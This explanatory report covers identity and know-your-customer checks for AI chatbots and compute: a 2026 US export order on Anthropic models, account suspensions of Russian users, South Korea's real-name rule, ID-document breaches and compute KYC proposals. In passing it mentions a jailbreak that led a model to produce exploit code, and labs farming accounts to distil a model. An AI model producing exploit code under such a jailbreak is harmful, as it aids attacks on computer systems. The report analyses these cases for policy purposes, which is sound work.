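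Anthropic replied that every other model it tested could also produce the exploit code, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to withdraw a model, no leading company could release new ones. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process.

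The two sides also disagreed about what happened before the release. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter after failing to persuade it. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it. Both accounts could be true if different agencies had given Anthropic different answers. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review.

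### How foreign users regained access

The government began to lift the restrictions on 26 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that a second letter let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a licence. The letter also exempted foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Access for these people then depended on their employer rather than their nationality. This was much easier to administer because the government could approve a short list of organisations, and each organisation already knew whom it employed.

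On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, with a new filter that Anthropic says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, sending them to an older Claude model. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to important new models, share what it learns about jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

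None of the published terms required Anthropic to check anyone's nationality. The new filter screens the requests of Americans and foreigners alike, which Anthropic can do without checking passports. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials, so the filter may not have been the deciding factor.

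### Location, billing country, residence and citizenship

A provider can roughly estimate a user's location, though a VPN can disguise it, and knows a subscriber's billing country. Anthropic asks customers to make sure their billing address matches their card's country of origin. Residence means where someone lives, and sometimes a permit proves their right to stay there. Citizenship is a legal tie to a state, and a person can keep it for life without living there. Someone who moves from Moscow to Auckland changes location in a day and may get a local bank card within weeks, but may never get a New Zealand passport.

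The June order relied on a legal category that doesn't exactly match any of these facts. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, export rules for foreigners in the United States do not apply to permanent residents (green card holders) or to protected people such as refugees. A Russian citizen with a green card therefore didn't count as a "foreign person", although many reports said the order covered all foreign nationals. But the letter also covered exports to any destination, so Anthropic may have needed a licence even for an American using Fable 5 abroad.

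The table applies this reading to four invented users.

| User | Location | Billing country | Citizenship | Licence required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American in Boston | United States | United States | United States | No |
| Russian with a green card in Boston | United States | United States | Russia | No |
| Indian student in Boston | United States | United States | India | Yes |
| American on holiday in Paris | France | United States | United States | Probably |

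Anthropic can't tell the three Boston users apart by location and billing country. Asking for passports could identify the Indian student, but it would also wrongly exclude the Russian with a green card unless Anthropic accepted proof of permanent residence. Anthropic's existing document check covered only some users and accepted driving licences, which in the United States generally don't prove citizenship.

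A nationality rule is even harder to apply to business accounts. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government over the order. Anthropic could have confirmed that the company was American and still not known which employee was using the model.

Export controls have long depended on nationality, but mostly in settings where someone can ask about it. When a company in the United States shares controlled technology with a foreign person there, this legally counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) determines the country by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. In its example, an Indian citizen with permanent residence in the United Kingdom counts as British for this purpose, even while visiting Germany. An employer can find these facts in a CV or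 a background check, but a chatbot provider would have to collect them from millions of strangers.

It is also doubtful whether these rules cover chatbot use at all. Mayer Brown points to three BIS opinions from 2009 to 2014, which did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export if the user did not receive the underlying technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly argues that a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or source code. Commerce could reply that a competitor can distil a model from its answers, but the essay argues that this reply is weak under the existing rules.

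### The people the June order affected

The regulation Lutnick cited deals with military intelligence users in specific countries, including China and Russia. His order applied to people from every country, so it also cut off security teams in allied countries. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether unrestricted models had the same abilities and what Anthropic would have to do to restore access.

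Blocking everyone kept foreign intelligence services from using Fable 5, at least through Anthropic's own service. A version open only to verified Americans would have spared most American users the shutdown, but it would have been less secure, because a foreign service could have used a stolen American account or paid an American to open one. The government may have thought a short, complete block was worth the disruption while officials assessed the jailbreak. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release as soon as possible, according to InfoQ (2026).

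### Reports of suspensions after Russian passport checks

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Russia, but people there have used it through VPNs. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) reported that users in Russia began complaining on 1 October that their accounts had been blocked. One was a manager at the Russian technology company Yandex, and another had paid $200 a month for more than a year. In letters to the users, Anthropic cited suspicious signals that pointed to a breach of its rules.

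The later complaints were harder to explain because they came from Russians in countries where Claude is available. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa, who wrote on Reddit that he used Claude for work. When Anthropic asked him to verify his identity, he uploaded his Russian passport and immediately lost his account, two days after paying for his subscription. Other people with Russian documents reported similar problems in Georgia and Armenia.

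Another user was blocked after showing a Russian passport. His appeal failed, but he could still export his data. A user in Georgia published a letter, apparently from Anthropic, saying that automated systems had detected "a large number of signals" of policy violations and that staff had confirmed the findings. The letter did not identify the violations. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) said that nobody had independently authenticated the letter or shown that nationality alone caused the suspensions.

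Anthropic has confirmed only its general rules. They list signing up from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban after verification, but do not list nationality. Anthropic says that Claude is available to customers "physically located" in a supported region, so eligibility depends on location. The company did not comment to Meduza on the complaints and appears not to have addressed them publicly since.

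A larger claim appeared on 30 November in Life.ru's *Claude закрывает двери* (2026). It quotes Ivan Kopylov, a technical lead at the Russian company MWS AI, who estimated that up to 90% of active Claude accounts from Russia might have faced restrictions, ranging from identity checks to full bans. Kopylov doesn't work for Anthropic, and the report gives no count of accounts to support his estimate. Even if the estimate is right, it mostly concerns people using Claude from Russia, whom Anthropic's published rules already exclude, so it doesn't help explain what happened to the subscriber in New Zealand.

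### Possible explanations for the suspensions

Anthropic may have an unpublished rule against Russian citizens. Several users in different countries lost access right after showing a passport, which supports this. However, Meduza found that some people with Chinese passports had passed the check, although Anthropic doesn't support China either. A ban on passports from all unsupported countries is therefore unlikely, but Anthropic could still treat Russian ones differently.

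The passport may also have been only the last of several signals. Some of these users may have opened their accounts while still in Russia, which would break the published rule even if they had since moved. The letter said staff had reviewed the signals. If that is true and the ban came seconds after the upload, they must have done the review before they saw the passport. The letter may also have been a standard text, since Anthropic gave a similar reason in its letters to users in Russia at the start of October.

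Complaints on social media can't show whether a Russian passport itself leads to a ban, because people who pass the check have little reason to post about it. Suppose 1,000 Russians abroad face the check and Anthropic bans 50 of them because they signed up from Moscow. If all 50 complain and the other 950 say nothing, it will look as if showing a Russian passport always leads to a ban. Anthropic could test whether nationality matters by comparing ban rates for Russians and other users with similar account histories, but it has published no such figures.

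A third possibility is that Anthropic treats a Russian passport as evidence that someone lives in Russia. Meduza reported that the bans affected users abroad who had no residence permit in another country, which fits this explanation. Anthropic would then have been using citizenship to guess location in October, whereas in June it had information about location but needed to know citizenship.

That guess could be right most of the time and still exclude many legitimate customers. Suppose 10,000 flagged users show Russian passports, and 9,000 of them are in Russia using VPNs. If Anthropic bans all 10,000, it also bans 1,000 people who live in supported countries. It could avoid many of these mistakes by also accepting a visa, a residence permit or a local bank card as evidence of where the user lives. The subscriber in New Zealand could have shown his four-year visa. The BIS rule for deemed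 exports would still treat him as Russian because he had no permanent residence in New Zealand, but Anthropic's published terms don't use that test.

Anthropic's stated reasons for its regional limits mainly concern companies. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, it said that companies controlled from places such as China could use its models to develop competing AI, for example through distillation. It therefore excluded companies more than 50% owned from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. In *Anthropic started requiring government-issued photo IDs and selfies from some users*, Osawa described the purpose of the document checks more broadly, as keeping out users from US adversaries such as China, Russia and North Korea.

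Passport checks are poorly suited to either purpose. An AI lab that buys access through a reseller can use accounts verified by paid stand-ins from supported countries. A Russian developer in New Zealand who subscribes under his own name may have only a Russian passport.

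## What identity checks cost users: South Korea's real-name rule and later data leaks

Anthropic and OpenAI ask only some of their users for a passport. Between 2007 and 2012, South Korea required everyone to prove their identity before posting on a large public website. The rule was meant to stop insults and rumours, not AI misuse, but researchers have measured its effects, which is rare for such a broad identity requirement.

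### Whom the rule covered

The rule followed several cases around 2005 in which internet users exposed and abused private individuals. In one, a woman refused to clean up after her dog on the subway. A witness posted her picture, and within days strangers had uncovered her identity and her past.

The rule took effect in July 2007. The Constitutional Court of Korea's *2010 Heon Ma 47, 252 (consolidated)* (2012), which later struck it down, describes which sites it covered. It first applied to web portals and sites for user-created content with at least 300,000 daily users, and to news sites with at least 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every type of site, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153.

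People could still post under a nickname, but the site had to verify the person behind it. Most sites paid a credit rating company to check the user's name against their resident registration number, South Korea's national ID number. The site then had to keep the identity record until six months after the post was taken down, which might mean keeping it indefinitely.

The regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, exempted blogs, members-only sites and social networks because it considered them private.

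### What happened to abusive posts

Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, compared two political forums before and after the rule took effect. People used nicknames on the forum run by a large portal, but already posted under their real names on the one run by a newspaper. Cho and Kim searched the posts for 34 swear words and 52 slanderous expressions, and used the same months of 2006 as a control. The table shows the share of posts that contained such language in the 60 days before and after.

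| Forum and type of language | 2007, before and after the rule | 2006, same periods |
|---|---|---|
| Nicknames, swear words | 5.2% → 3.7% | 6.0% → 6.7% |
| Nicknames, slander | 31.2% → 22.7% | 29.2% → 33.5% |
| Real names, swear words | 4.7% → 4.7% | 6.9% → 5.2% |
| Real names, slander | 18.9% → 17.7% | 21.6% → 17.8% |

On the nickname forum, swearing fell by about 1.5 percentage points, whereas it had risen by 0.7 points a year earlier. Slander probably fell by less than the paper's table shows. The table lists 22.7% of posts as slanderous after the rule, but the paper's counts, about 5,400 slanderous posts a month out of roughly 19,300, give 28%. Slander would still have fallen by about three points, whereas it had risen in the same season the year before.

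The number of abusive posts could rise even when their share fell. Over six months, the share of posts with swear words fell from 5.6% to 3.3%, but the number of such posts rose from about 1,000 to 1,350 a month because the forum became much busier.

It is also unclear how much of the change the identity check itself caused. Most large Korean sites had already verified their members at sign-up, so those members didn't have to do anything new in July 2007. For them, the main difference may have been the publicity, which reminded them that the police could find them.

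Other studies found weaker effects. Woo, Nah and Choi (2010), in *인터넷 게시판 실명제의 효과에 대한 실증 연구*, found that abuse on another portal's message boards fell in replies but not in original posts. The drop was mostly in replies to abusive posts. Cho and Kim criticise this study for using a small sample and covering only ten days on either side of the change. According to Poynter (2012), the regulator's own study found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9%.

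The evidence on participation is mixed too. On Cho and Kim's nickname forum, daily posts fell from 462 in the three weeks before the rule to 388 in the three weeks after, but the number of people posting hardly changed, and there was no lasting decline. However, only 31% of those who had posted in the month before the rule posted again in the month after, compared with 37% a year earlier. Woo and colleagues found fewer posts and replies, and more posts that people later deleted.

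### The leak of 35 million users' data

In July 2011, hackers broke into SK Communications, which ran the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, and appear to have taken the personal data of more than 35 million users, in a country of about 50 million people. Yoon (2011) reports that the data included names, email addresses, phone numbers, passwords and resident registration numbers. The company had encrypted the passwords and registration numbers. The regulator called the breach the country's biggest ever.

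The legal blog Inside Privacy argued that the real-name rule had made the breach worse. This is plausible for Nate, but the rule can't explain all the damage, because Korean sites commonly collected registration numbers before it existed and the regulator exempted social networks such as Cyworld. The rule did require covered sites to keep identity records they might otherwise have deleted. Within weeks of the leak, the government reaffirmed its plans to abolish the requirement.

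### Why the Constitutional Court struck the rule down

On 23 August 2012, South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously declared the real-name rule unconstitutional, in a case brought by an online newspaper and three people who had tried to comment anonymously on YouTube's Korean site and two news sites.

The Constitutional Court accepted that the government had a legitimate aim, and it rejected the claim that the rule was censorship, since the check did not depend on what a post said. But it held that the state could protect victims in less intrusive ways. Sites could remove illegal posts, victims could sue, and the police could usually trace a poster through an IP address. A poster could avoid being traced by using someone else's computer, but could also get around the identity check by using someone else's name and number.

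The judges also saw little public benefit to weigh against the rule's harms. Research submitted by the regulator did not show that abusive posts had fallen significantly, and users could move to foreign sites. The court objected that the rule treated citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers". People unsure of what the law prohibited were likely to say nothing once they had given their names, and foreigners and overseas Koreans without a registration number could not post. The stored records could leak, and the police could request them for unrelated purposes.

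Some identity checks remained in South Korea after the ruling. In 2022 the same court voted five to four to uphold them on message boards run by public institutions (Choi, *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*).

### Public comments and private conversations

The Korean figures on swearing are poor evidence of whether an identity check would deter AI misuse, because Korean commenters wrote for the public and most ChatGPT users write only to the model. Someone insulted in a public comment can see it and complain, which gives the writer a reason to be careful. When someone asks a chatbot for malware, no victim sees the request. The provider can detect and refuse it without knowing the user's name, but has no complaint to alert it.

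Identity checks could harm AI users more than people who post online, because people tell a chatbot things they would never post. South Korea's regulator left private communication out of its rule for a similar reason. The court added that people who only read a website don't need to identify themselves, since reading can't violate anyone's rights. Asking a chatbot about a disease is much like reading, unlike asking it to write a password stealer, but a check at sign-up treats both users the same way.

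The court's point about foreign sites applies more directly. Someone who doesn't want to show Anthropic a passport can use another company's chatbot or download an open-weight model.

### Leaks of identity documents since 2025

In September 2025, Discord discovered that someone had entered its customer-service system through a contractor's compromised device, according to its *Notice of Data Incident* (2025). Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) reports that about 70,000 users may have had photos of their government IDs exposed. The attackers claimed to have more than two million photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*, but they were trying to extort money from Discord and had a reason to exaggerate.

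The contractor had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages. A company can delete a photo within seconds of an automated check, but it usually has to keep one submitted for an appeal until a person can review it. It may therefore keep documents longest for users who failed the automated check. Anthropic reviews such documents on Persona's platform, which at least avoids making extra copies.

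Persona, which runs the checks for both Anthropic and OpenAI, had a much less serious incident in February 2026. Researchers found nearly 2,500 of its files open to anyone on the internet. Gioino (2026) reports in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* that the files described 269 types of check, including face comparisons against watchlists and searches for news linking a person to terrorism or espionage. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, replied that customers choose from these options.

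Persona's *Post-incident review* (Harris, 2026) says the files came from a test server, contained no customer data, and were a readable version of code that every user's browser downloads anyway. Persona shut the server down 24 minutes after its security team heard about it. The incident revealed what Persona's software can do, but neither account reports that anyone's documents leaked.

Persona then asked the security firm Trail of Bits to examine its code. *An independent code review of Persona's data practices* (Song, 2026) reports that the reviewers found no back door for the police and no sign that Persona sends facial data to law enforcement databases. They also confirmed that the software limits the storage of biometric data to three years. Customers choose the period within that limit, and Persona advises them to delete the data immediately unless a regulation requires them to keep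 it. The review took three engineering weeks and did not include customer data. Song acknowledges that a company determined to hide something could keep it out of the code.

A far larger leak came from IDScan, a company that checks IDs for entertainment venues, car rental firms and cannabis shops. No report links IDScan to an AI provider. The company stored the scans in its cloud and used them to verify later visits. Hackers had access from April to September 2026, and IDScan estimated that they took data on 13 to 15 million people (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*). A later filing put the number at 13 million (Gonzales, 2026, *IDScan Breach Filing*).

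Smalley (2026) reported in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* that a criminal marketplace advertised 153 million licence scans from the breach. Both numbers could be right if the average person had shown their licence more than ten times, but IDScan has not seen everything the hackers took.

### Stolen documents, exposed conversations and government access

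These leaks mainly create a risk of fraud. A criminal can use a stolen licence to impersonate its owner or to model a forgery. The owner can get a new licence, but their face and date of birth will stay the same. Anthropic doesn't accept photos of documents, which makes a stolen scan less useful for opening a verified Claude account, though a forger could print it on a card.

A link between a user's name and their conversations can do harm even if their identity document never leaks. An employer could learn about an illness, or a violent partner about a plan to leave. Persona holds the documents and Anthropic holds the conversations, so a thief who broke into Persona alone would not get the conversations. The separation protects users less if the thief breaks into Anthropic, whose account records may contain their names.

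A government can get both sets of records without hacking anyone. Anthropic says on its help page that it shares identity data with outsiders only when valid legal processes require it, but the July privacy policy also lets it disclose data on its own judgement. Either way, users depend on the laws of the countries that can compel Anthropic to hand over data, and an identity check that was safe when they took it may become dangerous after a change of government.

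Deleting the document quickly reduces the risk of fraud, but it does little about the other two risks if the provider keeps the verified name with the account.

### People who can't pass

More than 800 million people, about one in ten, have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. Over half are children whose births were never registered. Anthropic doesn't allow children to use Claude, so a universal document check would exclude fewer than 400 million adults. Many of them probably don't use chatbots yet, but a check could keep them out as internet access spreads.

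ID ownership is very uneven. About 80% of adults in sub-Saharan Africa have an ID, and in nine countries fewer than 70% do. In Niger, men are up to 20 percentage points more likely than women to have one. In low-income countries, 46% of adults without an ID cite the documents required to get one, 44% the distance to a registration office and 40% the cost, according to the 2021 edition of the World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset*.

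A phone check is not always an alternative to an ID check, because about 41% of adults without an ID say they can't buy a SIM card. Switching to official digital IDs would exclude even more people, since 2.9 billion have no access to one that works for online transactions.

People with valid documents can also fail identity checks because the software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. The US General Services Administration organised a test of five commercial systems that compare a selfie with an ID. According to ID Tech, researchers measured how often each system wrongly rejected genuine users among 3,991 participants, and only two of the five showed no bias by age, gender, race or skin tone. Biometric Update's *GSA equity test shows selfie biometrics effective* emphasised how much performance depended on the vendor. The AI provider picks the vendor, so users can't switch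 to a better one if the software works poorly for them.

Suppose a system wrongly rejects 5% of one group and 15% of another. Among 10,000 honest users from each group, it would turn away 500 from the first and 1,500 from the second. In 2019, Patrick Grother of the US standards agency NIST noted that a second attempt can usually fix such a rejection, as Biometric Update reported. Three attempts would cut the 15% to about 0.3% if every rejection were pure chance, but software that works poorly on a person's skin tone will probably fail again on the next photo. These users need a human reviewer, so their documents may have to be stored longer.

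### Wrongful bans and what depends on one login

In late November 2026, the programmer Noah Dunnagan found that Google had disabled an account he had created a few years earlier. Google said in its notice that a bot had created the account or used it alongside several others, the kind of activity account linking tries to detect. Dunnagan suspected that the ban was related to his use of Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool. After his post on X attracted attention, Google restored the account and called the ban a mistake unrelated to its AI services, according to TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026). Google's automated systems had detected unusual signals that could have meant the account was hijacked.

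Google says such mistakes are extremely rare but gives no figure. It has billions of users, so if it wrongly disabled even one account in 100,000 each year, there would be 20,000 wrongful bans for every two billion accounts. Most of those people could not count on a post on X becoming popular and would have to use Google's ordinary support process.

They can also lose more than access to a chatbot. A Google account can hold someone's email, files and photos, and many people use it to log in to other companies' services. Without their email, they may be unable to reset a password elsewhere or receive the answer to an appeal. An account that stays disabled for a year may become eligible for deletion. Dunnagan lost access to only his secondary account, and Google said it had deleted none of his data, but other users reported that their files and emails were missing when they got their accounts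 back.

A company that offers both email and AI could limit the damage from a suspension by suspending only the AI service when it suspects AI misuse. Google responded by expanding checks by text message, which helps honest users because more people can unlock a suspended account without waiting for Google's support team. A text message may prove that the owner is back in control, but it can't prove that the owner never ran a bot, and an owner who has changed phone numbers may be unable to receive it.

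Anthropic describes its document check for flagged users as a similar route to an appeal. But some Russians reported losing their accounts after showing their passports.

### The case for anonymous use and for a narrow check

Anonymity may matter most to people with the most to fear from being identified. Someone who wants to leave a violent partner, report an employer or understand a stigmatised illness may need advice before they are ready to tell anyone. They can't verify that a company has deleted their data as promised, or undo a leak. If they decide not to ask, nobody will record it as a harm caused by the check. Serious misusers can still buy a stolen account or pay someone to pass the check for them. South Korea's Constitutional Court argued similarly about public speech. It held that a few abusers did not justify restricting the great majority, and that anonymity lets people without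 power criticise those who have it.

This is a strong argument against checking everyone. It is weaker against checking only people who want help breaking into computer networks, because they can still ask about an illness from an unverified account. A narrow check also puts far fewer documents at risk, especially if the provider deletes them quickly. If 20,000 people a year apply for restricted capabilities, a provider that keeps each document for a week holds about 400 at any time, compared with 60,000 if it keeps them for three years.

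Quick deletion helps less if hackers stay in the system, because they can copy new documents as they arrive. Over five months, about as long as hackers had access to IDScan, they could copy more than 8,000 documents even if the provider deleted each one after a week. That is still far fewer than the roughly 68,000 they could take if the provider kept documents for three years.

However, a narrow identity check may later expand. South Korea's rule covered four times as many websites in 2009 as it had the year before, without any new evidence that it worked. Anthropic's open-ended list of reasons for requesting a document would allow a similar expansion. Short retention also makes bans harder to enforce, because a provider that deletes everything it learned from a banned user's passport can't recognise that passport if the person returns. The provider has to keep at least some record that allows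 a match.

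## Proposals to make know-your-customer checks a legal duty

Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their identity checks voluntarily and can change or drop them. A legal duty would bind their competitors too. But the most detailed proposals apply to companies that rent out computing power, not to companies that offer a finished model. They are aimed at people who want to train a powerful model, which requires buying or renting thousands of chips. They may never affect someone who wants ChatGPT to write a password stealer, because that person needs only an OpenAI account.

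### Egan and Heim's proposal for computing power

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed know-your-customer checks for the largest customers of cloud companies. The United States had banned the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet. American cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting the chips.

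The check would apply to customers whose chips perform more than a set total number of calculations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train models such as GPT-4, which they estimated at about $50 million of computing. Cloud companies bill by the hour for each chip, so they can estimate the total without looking at the customer's data. The companies would get a warning when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off anyone who reached it without completing the check.

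To verify a customer, the cloud company would check the customer's registration, directors and beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the customer or own at least a quarter of it. It would also ask what the computing was for and whether the customer was renting it out to others.

The cloud company would then report customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Warning signs could include unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing than today's leading models need. Egan and Heim also proposed requiring cloud companies to get a licence before serving any customer above the threshold who was on the Entity List, the US government's list of restricted foreign organisations. The government could order a company to stop serving a customer who broke the rules.

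Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers, who might then turn to other suppliers or build their own computing capacity. They argued that renting out chips gives the United States more control than selling them, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, but nobody can recall a chip that has left the country.

Their scheme would have covered only a handful of models in 2023. They accepted that it would miss smaller dangerous models, and they did not address the computing a finished model uses to answer requests. The scheme would therefore not have affected the ScopeCreep developer. The company using the chips in that case was OpenAI, which would have passed the check.

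### Cloud companies as intermediaries

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea further by comparing cloud companies with airlines, which check passengers' identities for the government and turn some away. A cloud company could similarly protect AI models from theft, keep records, verify what customers tell it and cut off those who break the rules.

Heim and colleagues considered record keeping and closing accounts highly feasible, since cloud companies already do both. They considered identity checks harder, because customers can fake much of the information that cloud companies collect, including names and internet addresses. For the largest customers, they pointed to banks' "enhanced due diligence", which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's owners. Such checks are feasible for a few dozen cloud customers but not for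 a chatbot provider's millions of users.

A cloud company can also estimate what kind of work its chips are doing from signs such as their power use and the traffic between them. In research settings, software has distinguished between types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake led to a report to a regulator.

A customer might try to stay below the threshold by dividing the work among several cloud companies. For example, it could rent the same number of chips from three companies in turn, for 30 days each, so that each company would see only a third of the total. Heim and colleagues therefore recommended also measuring the rate of use, since each company would still see a cluster large enough to cross the threshold if it kept running.

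Their definition of a compute provider excludes services that offer access to ready-made models. They wrote that the same approach might still help regulate those services, but they did not work out how.

### The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed broader rules for cloud companies. According to the law firm Blank Rome, American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to identify foreign customers, Commerce could restrict service to particular foreigners or countries, and the companies would have to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

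According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the reporting duty applied when a company was aware of a high probability that such training was taking place, including cases of wilful blindness, where the company deliberately avoided finding out.

Egan and Heim's scheme was limited to customers spending millions, but the proposed identity check also covered free and trial offers, according to Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024). AWS would have had to identify foreign customers using only a sign-up credit, such as those the Claude reseller pooled. That could have raised the cost of farming accounts, though a farmer could still have hired stand-ins or claimed to be American.

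The definition covered services on which customers can run software that is "not predefined". ChatGPT users choose what to ask but can't replace the model with their own software, so the identity duty probably wouldn't have applied to ChatGPT.

The proposed rule covered many companies that have little to do with AI. Slack, Duffy and colleagues warned in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the rule could be burdensome and would also apply to proxy services and companies that help websites load faster. These companies would have had to identify foreign customers even if none of them had ever trained a model.

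The proposal appears never to have become law. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The proposal rested on two executive orders, one from Donald Trump and one from Joe Biden, and Trump revoked Biden's in January 2025. Commerce issued separate rules on the subject in 2026.

### Newer rules and bills on remote access

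In January 2026, the US Commerce Department attached a know-your-customer (KYC) condition to some chip sales to China. The buyer must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026).

A much wider rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts the supply of advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect owners the customers have in those places. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that data centres serving such companies must identify their end users.

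The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get a licence, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for buyers with American headquarters, provided the exporter reports the sales.

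The November rule controls which chips a data centre can buy. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let Commerce regulate the remote use of chips. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It was waiting for a Senate vote at the end of July, and in mid-November Tang described it only as having passed the House.

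The Remote Access Security Act would not itself require anyone to show ID. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that Commerce would decide later which technologies, countries and users to cover. In ARI's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), supporters of the bill argue that Commerce can't fully enforce its chip controls while foreign customers can rent chips they are not allowed to buy. IAPS's research brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill's aim but argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

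IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that the Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, would allow but not require cloud companies to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. The information would go to the government rather than to other companies.

These measures mainly concern who can use American chips. They would not have stopped Chinese labs from collecting Claude's answers through thousands of accounts, because the labs never rented the chips that produced those answers. They could make it harder for a lab that depends on rented American chips to train a new model on the answers.

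### Duties on companies that offer a model

Companies that offer a model could base the check on what the model can do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a plan in which a developer would test its models for dangerous capabilities and restrict any it found to vetted users and approved purposes. The developer would combine this with monitoring, safeguards in the model and protection against theft. This was a company's safety plan, not a draft law. It closely resembles the verified access that OpenAI and Anthropic now offer for security work.

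A law based on this idea would need somebody to decide which capabilities count as dangerous, and to update the list regularly as open-weight models catch up. A threshold based on computing is easier to apply, because the cloud company's billing records show how much each customer uses. But the amount a customer uses is a poor guide to the harm a finished model can do. Answering twenty questions about a planned attack takes almost no computing, while translating millions of product descriptions takes a great deal.

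The reported proposals in Congress for model developers focus on the models. *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a June bill that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. One of the bills would require developers to be more open about their models, report incidents and accept outside audits.

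A developer could meet all of these duties without learning any user's name or telling another company whom it had banned. It is unclear whether any other 2026 law or bill goes further. For now, Anthropic and OpenAI carry out their checks under their own rules.

### What banks' experience suggests

Banks have the longest experience with KYC, and their record raises concerns about both cost and compliance. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on preventing financial crime in 2022. The American figure is about $120 per resident. It covers much more than identity checks, and it comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services.

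These figures don't show whether the spending was worthwhile, which also depends on how much illegal money the checks intercepted and how many harmless customers lost their accounts because a bank considered them too much trouble. Egan and Heim give no figures for either, so their evidence supports copying banks' methods more than it supports expecting a particular result.

The history of American bank reporting shows that a legal duty achieves little without enforcement. Regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Customers also became more evasive. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split larger sums across several days or accounts. Congress later made this practice, called structuring, a crime.

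An account pool can defeat a usage threshold in the same way. The accounts in the Alibaba campaign that Anthropic reported in June averaged about 1,150 exchanges each over 45 days. If the law had required an identity check above 2,000 exchanges, the average account would have stayed well below that limit. The provider would have had to link the accounts to know that the threshold applied. Congress could make it a crime to split AI use among accounts, but that would have little effect on resellers in China.

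Another gap is shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and have long made it hard for the US Treasury to find out who is behind an account. Egan and Heim hoped that new rules on disclosing beneficial owners would help, but expected that people with enough at stake would keep hiding. Anthropic says MiniMax set up its reseller through a shell company, so this problem already exists in AI.

Some of banks' methods should transfer well to AI providers, which can ask who owns a large customer, look more closely at risky customers and watch for changes after the account opens. Large training jobs may be harder to split up than bank deposits, because developers want thousands of chips connected in one place, but requests to a chatbot are very easy to split up.

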